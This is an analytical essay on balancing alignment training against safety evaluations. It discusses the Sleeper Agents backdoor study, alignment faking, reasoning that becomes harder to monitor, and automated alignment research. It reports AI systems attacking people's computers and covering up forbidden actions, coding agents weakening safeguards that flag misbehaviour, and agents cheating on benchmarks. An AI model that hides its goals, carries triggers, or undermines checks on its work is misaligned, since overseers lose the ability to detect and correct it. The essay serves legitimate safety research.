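Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, distinguishes two tasks in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025): getting a model to behave well where people can check, and getting it to behave well for reasons that also hold where they can't. Hubinger calls the second task inner alignment.

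Hubinger thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, and that developers can train away problems they can easily detect. The misaligned models found so far were easy to catch because they wrote down their bad intentions and misbehaved in made-up scenarios, so developers could try a remedy and see whether it worked. Success with these models doesn't show what would happen with one that hides its intentions well.

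Hubinger worries most about training models on long tasks in the real world. For example, training a model to run a business for profit would reward it for gaining money and influence. Enough of this training might give the model long-term goals of its own and a reason to behave well until nobody could change those goals. The model would then score well whatever its goals were, so rewards based on results would no longer correct them. In early 2024, Hubinger put the chance of a catastrophic problem of this kind at 20–25%. Hubinger still considered it the most concerning possibility in late 2025, though developers had done little such training.

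Other researchers are more relaxed. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because doing more speculative alignment work seemed pointless. Garriga-Alonso argues that developers can fail many times and learn from each mistake, because no single new model will be powerful enough to take over. Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, agrees that developers can improve their safeguards step by step, but says they are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet.

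Learning from mistakes is a good reply to the second premise, because real use also tests a model, on a far larger scale than any evaluation. For example, the attacks on outsiders in July 2026 revealed a problem that Anthropic's own tests had missed. But developers can learn only from mistakes that they find out about and that do limited damage. A model that misbehaves only when it is confident of success may not make any small mistakes before a serious one.

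Some kinds of mistake are also getting harder to notice. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Hubinger hopes that examining models' internals will make up for this. A more capable model may be better at acting aligned in a test, but it isn't clearly better at doing so without thinking about the test.

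### Sleeper agents

The best-known example of safety training that seemed to work but didn't is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In a related experiment, they gave a model safety training on inputs that had made it misbehave without its trigger, and it learned to recognise the trigger more precisely. It looked safe in tests without the trigger but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

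The researchers had planted the flaw, so the study didn't show that ordinary training would produce a similar one. A few months later, Anthropic researchers found that a simple detector could predict from the models' internal activity, with high accuracy, when they were about to misbehave. This was encouraging, though the detector had been tested only on planted flaws.

Models have since become misaligned without anyone intending it. Hubinger says this can happen when a model learns to cheat on its training tasks and the dishonesty spreads to other behaviour. One remedy is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable on those tasks, so that it doesn't see itself as dishonest in general. The misalignment was easy to detect, so developers could compare models trained with and without the remedy and confirm that it helps.

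### Trusting the method instead of the model

If developers can't test a model where it matters most, they need some other reason to expect it to behave well there. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls this the problem of "generalization without room for mistakes". An AI has to turn down its first real chance to go rogue, and nobody can safely test beforehand whether it will. Carlsmith suggests four steps:

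1. Make sure that the AI follows instructions on safe inputs, where it couldn't successfully go rogue, and check this accurately.
2. Make sure that it isn't faking good behaviour on those inputs.
3. Study how its behaviour generalises among safe inputs until there are good grounds for predicting what it will do on dangerous ones.
4. Give it instructions that rule out going rogue.

The third step depends heavily on the second. If an AI isn't trying to mislead anyone, predicting how it will behave in a new situation is an ordinary scientific problem. Researchers can study comparable changes that are safe to test, such as going from giving advice to acting alone in the honeypot experiments. But if the AI is faking, its behaviour on safe inputs may not help them predict what it will do in the new situation.

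Hubinger has a similar idea, called "one-shotting alignment". Developers would design a training procedure they trust to produce an aligned model even if they can't evaluate the result. Hubinger expects the best evidence for such a procedure to come from careful trials on models with deliberately created flaws, where researchers can check whether it works.

Someone can trust a random error-correcting code without measuring its minimum distance, because a proof shows that nearly all random codes are good. Developers could similarly trust a safety-training method without measuring its result on a given model, but they would have to rely on experiments with other models instead of a proof. Those experiments would still require accurate measurements, though developers could make them on models whose safety is easier to measure.

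The result of a trial on one model may not hold for another. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave before giving them alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. A trial is therefore informative only if it matches the real training run in every factor that affects the outcome, and nobody has a complete list of those factors.

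### What if measuring were easy?

Even perfect measurement wouldn't make alignment easy in every case. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies how many messages people and AIs must exchange to agree about their tasks. For each task, everyone estimates the same quantity, such as how good the outcome is. Two of them count as agreeing if their estimates differ by at most ε, and the chance that this fails must be no more than δ. The main theorem makes generous assumptions:

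- Everyone is perfectly rational, has unlimited computing power and wants to cooperate.
- Each task has a finite number of possible states.
- At the start, everyone knows which states the others could tell apart.
- Messages arrive without errors.

The participants may start with different beliefs about how likely each state is. With N participants, M tasks and up to D states per task, Nayebi proves that they can reach agreement after a number of messages of order

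MN<sup>2</sup>D + M<sup>3</sup>N<sup>7</sup>/(ε<sup>2</sup>δ<sup>2</sup>).

For one person, one AI and one task, this is D + 1/(ε<sup>2</sup>δ<sup>2</sup>), up to constant factors. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the second term is 10,000. But a task that depends on 100 yes-or-no facts has 2<sup>100</sup> states, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, so D makes the total impractically large. An earlier theorem by Aaronson shows that D drops out if both sides start with the same beliefs. About 1/(δε<sup>2</sup>) messages are then enough, which is on the order of 1,000 for the same ε and δ.

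The formula is an upper bound, so a better method might need fewer messages. Nayebi also proves a lower bound: if the number of tasks or participants is exponentially large, every method needs an exponentially large amount of communication in the worst case. Limited computing power and noisy messages add further exponential slowdowns to Nayebi's own method.

These results do limit what we can expect from training a safe model, but they concern agreement across a whole range of tasks, and many safety properties are much narrower. For example, a model can refuse to help make a nerve agent without agreeing with its users about anything else. Training also differs from a conversation between rational agents who start with unrelated beliefs, because language models learn a great deal about human values from their training text. This is a little like starting with shared beliefs, but nobody has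 shown that it is close enough for Aaronson's much smaller bound to apply.

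## How should effort be divided between evaluations and alignment techniques?

A developer can spend its research budget on alignment techniques, so that more of its models come out safe, or on evaluations, so that fewer unsafe ones get through. To compare the two, suppose the developer trains models one at a time, discards any that fail its test, and releases the first that passes. By Bayes' rule,

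odds that the released model is safe = base-rate odds × (share of safe models that pass ÷ share of unsafe models that pass).

Better training raises the odds that a model is safe before testing, and better testing increases how much a pass raises those odds. In the Alignment Forum's invented example, the odds that a model is safe start at 1 to 9. The test passes 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones, so a pass multiplies the odds by 9 and makes them even. The table shows what the developer gains by doubling the base rate of safe models, halving the false pass rate, or both.

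| Base rate | False pass rate | Chance that a passing model is safe | Training runs per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| 20% | 10% | 69% | 3.8 |
| 10% | 5% | 67% | 7.4 |
| 20% | 5% | 82% | 4.5 |

In the second and third rows, a model that passes is almost equally likely to be safe, because each change roughly doubles the odds. But the developer discards fewer models with better training and more with a stricter test. If a training run costs $10 million, getting one model that passes costs about $38 million with the better training and $74 million with the stricter test. The developer could spend $36 million more on finding the better training method and still break even on its first release.

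The difference matters less if retrying takes little compute. Alignment training usually comes after general training, which takes much more compute, so a developer can often redo only the alignment training.

### Keeping the test out of training

The developer could instead change the training objective to penalize models for failing the test. But an unsafe model that fails may be only a few small adjustments away from an unsafe model that passes. In that case, the penalty would mostly turn unsafe models that fail into unsafe models that pass. Nearly every model would then pass, and the chance that a passing model is safe would fall from 50% to the base rate of about 10%.

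When a detector stops flagging a model after a fix, developers usually can't tell whether they removed the flaw or only the sign that the detector picks up. For this reason, the Alignment Forum post recommends saving such tests for the end of training. Some researchers see this difficulty as the core of the alignment problem.

A published reply to the post objects that training on a measure can also raise the base rate of safe models. The measure could steer a weaker model, early in training, towards values that last, even if a capable model might easily fool it. Suppose this raises the base rate to 60%, while all safe models and 90% of unsafe ones now pass. A model that passes then has a 62.5% chance of being safe, compared with 50% from keeping the test out of training.

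The reply is right that this can happen, but the developer couldn't use the same test to confirm it. If the base rate had stayed at 10%, 91% of models would pass, and if it had risen to 60%, 96% would. Telling these two cases apart would take many training runs and very precise knowledge of the test's error rates. The developer needs a second test that wasn't used in training.

Experiments give some support to both sides. Anthropic's honeypot training improved honeypot scores without improving results on a broader audit, much as one would expect from the post's argument. But when Chen and colleagues' AI agents improved scores on several benchmarks, scores on a hidden benchmark improved too. The researchers used that hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then tested the chosen method with automated audits they hadn't used to choose it. The treated model did better than the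 untreated one for almost every problem and length of conversation.

Even if a test is never used in training, its scores become less reliable as developers use it to choose between methods. Suppose a developer tries 150 training methods that all do nothing, and random error in the test has a standard deviation of two points. The best of the 150 will seem to gain about five points. Chen and colleagues chose from roughly 150 methods per problem, and they warn that this inflates the winner's score. A fresh test corrects the score, but its scores also become less reliable once developers use it to choose methods.

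### Ideas that fail together

The 50% figure also assumes that every training run has an independent 10% chance of producing a safe model. Real training ideas come from one small research community and rely on similar data and models, so they may well succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy and every idea works, and a 90% chance that none does.

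If the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being safe. But if four models fail and the fifth passes, the fifth has about a one in 6,600 chance of being safe, because four failures in a row are much more likely if alignment is hard than if it is easy.

A developer who keeps retrying will eventually get a pass whether alignment is easy or hard. Its released model is therefore safe only 10% of the time, the same as if it had trained against the test. Reality is probably between this case and full independence, so a developer should count its failures. After several, it would do better to look for a different kind of training method than to try another variant of the same one.

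### When almost no models are safe

In the Alignment Forum post's more pessimistic case, with a 1% base rate of safe models and a weak test, a model that passes has only a 2% chance of being safe. Doubling the base rate or halving the false pass rate raises this to about 4%, and doing both raises it to 7.5%.

Several weak tests can do better if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each one passes 90% of safe models and 45% of unsafe ones. A model that passes seven of them has a 56% chance of being safe. But more than half of safe models would fail at least one of the seven, and the developer would need about 118 training runs to get one model that passes them all. If the tests all miss the same unsafe models, adding more tests helps very little.

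The next table shows how good a single test must be for a model that passes to have a 99% chance of being safe, assuming the test passes 90% of safe models. The third column uses the rule of three to estimate how many known unsafe models the test must catch without a miss to show that it is good enough.

| Base rate | Highest acceptable false pass rate | Unsafe models needed to check the test | Training runs per pass |
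|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.009% | 33,000 | 110 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 3,000 | 11 |
| 50% | 0.9% | 330 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 8% | 37 | 1.2 |

The 56 models in AuditBench would be enough only for the last row, and only if they counted as independent. If most models are unsafe, better training has to come first, because it would be impractical to find out whether a test was good enough. Once most models are safe, a test of ordinary quality adds a lot.

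Nobody knows which row describes the next generation of models. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that most current models are pretty well aligned. If so, the base rate is high now, but it may not stay high.

Some people therefore think the most urgent research is to find out how hard alignment is. If it is easy, developers can carry on, and if it is very hard, clear evidence might persuade governments and companies to stop. But measuring the base rate directly would be difficult. With the 90% test, 10.8% of models pass if the base rate is 1%, and 11.6% pass if it is 2%. Researchers would need to test thousands of models to detect that 0.8-point difference, and an error of one percentage point in the assumed false pass rate would have a larger effect on the results.

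### The price of the next doubling

Effort should go where it would improve safety most, even if another problem is harder. Suppose a team can double the odds that a released model is safe with one year of work on training or three years of work on tests. It should work on training, even though testing is harder. If it then runs out of good training ideas, and the next doubling would take five years of work on training, it should switch to tests, even though they are no easier than before.

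Someone who thinks verification is harder can therefore argue for either kind of work. One argument for evaluations is that tests are the bottleneck, because developers also use them to choose training methods. Suppose the 10% base rate is an average over ten methods, one of which produces safe models 82% of the time and the rest 2% of the time. With the 90% test, about 76% of the good method's models pass, compared with 12% for the others, so a developer who tested ten models from each method would almost certainly identify the good one. A passing model from that method has a 98% chance of being safe, compared with 50% for a passing model from a method picked at random.

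The same test is far more useful for comparing methods than for filtering models, provided that trial runs take little compute and results on small models usually carry over to large ones. The test also has to catch every kind of unsafe model, because otherwise a bad method that taught models to recognise the test would look like the best of the ten methods.

Tests also need constant upkeep. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Chen and colleagues say that benchmarks need adjusting for each model because the tasks get easier as models improve. If a test's false pass rate doubles with each generation of models, evaluators have to halve it each time to keep it constant.

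The opposite argument is that tests reveal too little for the effort they take. The best tool in AuditBench found 58% of planted behaviours. Even if it never flagged a safe model, a pass would multiply the odds that a model is safe by only 2.4, or by about 1.3 for the hardest type of model. By contrast, OpenAI and Apollo Research's training cut o3's measured rate of covert actions by a factor of about 30.

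These numbers measure different things, since a model that misbehaves less often isn't necessarily safe. The factor of 30 is also a test result, so anyone who uses it to argue for training is relying on tests. Still, training has produced large measured improvements, while nobody has shown a comparable improvement in finding hidden flaws.

### What research teams are choosing

Two teams that study the internals of models have recently moved towards more practical work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that Google DeepMind's team no longer focuses on ambitious reverse engineering of networks. The team now works directly on problems it thinks matter for making advanced AI go well, and measures its progress by experiment.

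Anthropic's team announced a similar change in December 2026. It now concentrates on monitoring models for misalignment they don't put into words, and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey's reasons include the worry that models' written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring, and the need to find out why Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

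This is mostly an argument for better checking, but tracing the causes of a model's behavior also helps with training. If investigators find that a certain kind of training task taught a model to cover up its actions, the developer knows what to change. Lindsey also wants interpretability to help predict how training will affect alignment. Such work doesn't fit clearly under either evaluations or alignment techniques.

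The reply to the Alignment Forum post makes a case for training. It recommends that developers seriously consider building models that always have a property, when they can, instead of testing for it. This works for the press controller, but developers rarely know how to guarantee a property of a language model this way.

### Where the people and money go now

There is little public data on how effort is currently divided between evaluations and alignment techniques. The best comes from OpenAI, which counts its researchers' contributions in workweeks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that contributions to safety and alignment rose 77% from January to September, the largest absolute increase of any research area OpenAI tracked. OpenAI linked the rise to new hires, staff who moved into safety work, and the aftermath of a July incident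 involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The figure is a rough proxy for effort, and it covers safety and alignment as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the increase went into evaluations.

Checking also takes computing power. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Unlike an evaluation before release, monitoring uses computing power on an ongoing basis.

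Restricting risky work doesn't automatically free computing power for safety research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company restricted work on its Astra model in August because of early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. In the following week, the number of processors allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of what Astra lost, so the total hardly changed.

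### When AI does the research

The figures above mostly count human effort, but at OpenAI agents already work more hours than people. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. EconoTimes reports that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the increase may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over, rather than from gains in the agents' ability.

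Success also varied widely by task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The first figure is encouraging for evaluations, although noticing that a training run has gone wrong is probably much easier than noticing that the resulting model is deceptive.

Agents have made it cheap to search for training methods where good benchmarks exist. Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour each, compared with $150 an hour for each human researcher in the same study. Five agents working for two days would cost $960, plus training compute, while one researcher would cost $1,200 for eight hours. On all seven problems for which people proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is unfair to the people,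 who couldn't test and revise their ideas.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best training data brought the model's score on an automated alignment audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 chose its data using the same audit, so the 65% probably overstates how well it did, but the result still suggests that agents can do a large part of this work.

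Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. This would shift human effort towards measurement. The approach is limited because agents have no score to improve when a problem is new or rare and has no benchmark. Chen and colleagues first claimed in the paper's title that automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures, but the later title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), drops "reliably" and refers only to well-characterized failures.

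### Research that nobody can check by experiment

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes kinds of research by how people can evaluate them. People judge some work only by whether a number went up. They judge ordinary science by experiments and mathematics, and have a good record of doing so. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue, and often they never agree.

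Much alignment research is ordinary science in this sense, such as planting a flaw in a model and measuring how often auditors find it. Deciding what that result implies about a future model that nobody can safely test is largely conceptual. Evaluations and alignment techniques both involve both kinds of work, so handing research to AI doesn't uniformly favour either. It reduces the human effort needed for benchmarked and experimental work, but people still have to make the judgments that no experiment can settle in time.

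Suppose a safety project takes six months of experiments and four months of conceptual work. If agents make the experiments ten times as fast, the project takes 4.6 months instead of ten, and conceptual work makes up 87% of it instead of 40%. Another tenfold speedup of the experiments would save only about two weeks. OpenAI expects a similar shift in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more of people's time. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of its agents' output in August.

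Carlsmith recommends automating the experimental work first and using it to improve how people check conceptual work. For instance, researchers could write philosophical arguments with subtle mistakes, find people who miss the mistakes, and test whether help from an AI lets them do better. They could also keep recent physics results out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach the same results.

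These experiments test ways of checking the research itself. People can also check the process behind it, much as a reader may trust a physics textbook because of who wrote and reviewed it. For example, people can train an AI on easy problems and test it on harder ones that they can still check. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on problems too hard for people to check, provided it isn't faking.

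Carlsmith takes some comfort from commercial incentives. Companies that want AI to do biology or design products also need to know whether its work is good, so they will pay to solve many of the same problems. But they may solve them too late, and mistakes in safety research can do more harm. If an AI makes a mistake in capabilities research, a training run may fail and the developer can try again, but if it wrongly argues that a dangerous model is safe, there may be no second attempt.

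An automated research programme could fail to find a way to align the next model, and the developers would at least know they had failed. It could also produce a convincing safety assessment with errors that neither people nor agents notice, and the developers would then think they had succeeded. Bowkis and colleagues think such errors are likely even if no AI is trying to cause them.

Agents sometimes undermine the checks on their work. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. In Chen and colleagues' study, monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had only rerun the same method, hoping for a luckier score. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but they note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

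For problems that already have several good benchmarks, another researcher would probably add more by building a test that the agents have never seen than by proposing another training method. The researcher could calibrate the test on planted flaws and keep it out of both training and the choice of methods. For problems without benchmarks, the first job is to find out what the failure looks like, which may require investigating a real incident. If very few models appear safe on new tests, most of the effort should go back to training, with methods that differ from those that have already failed.
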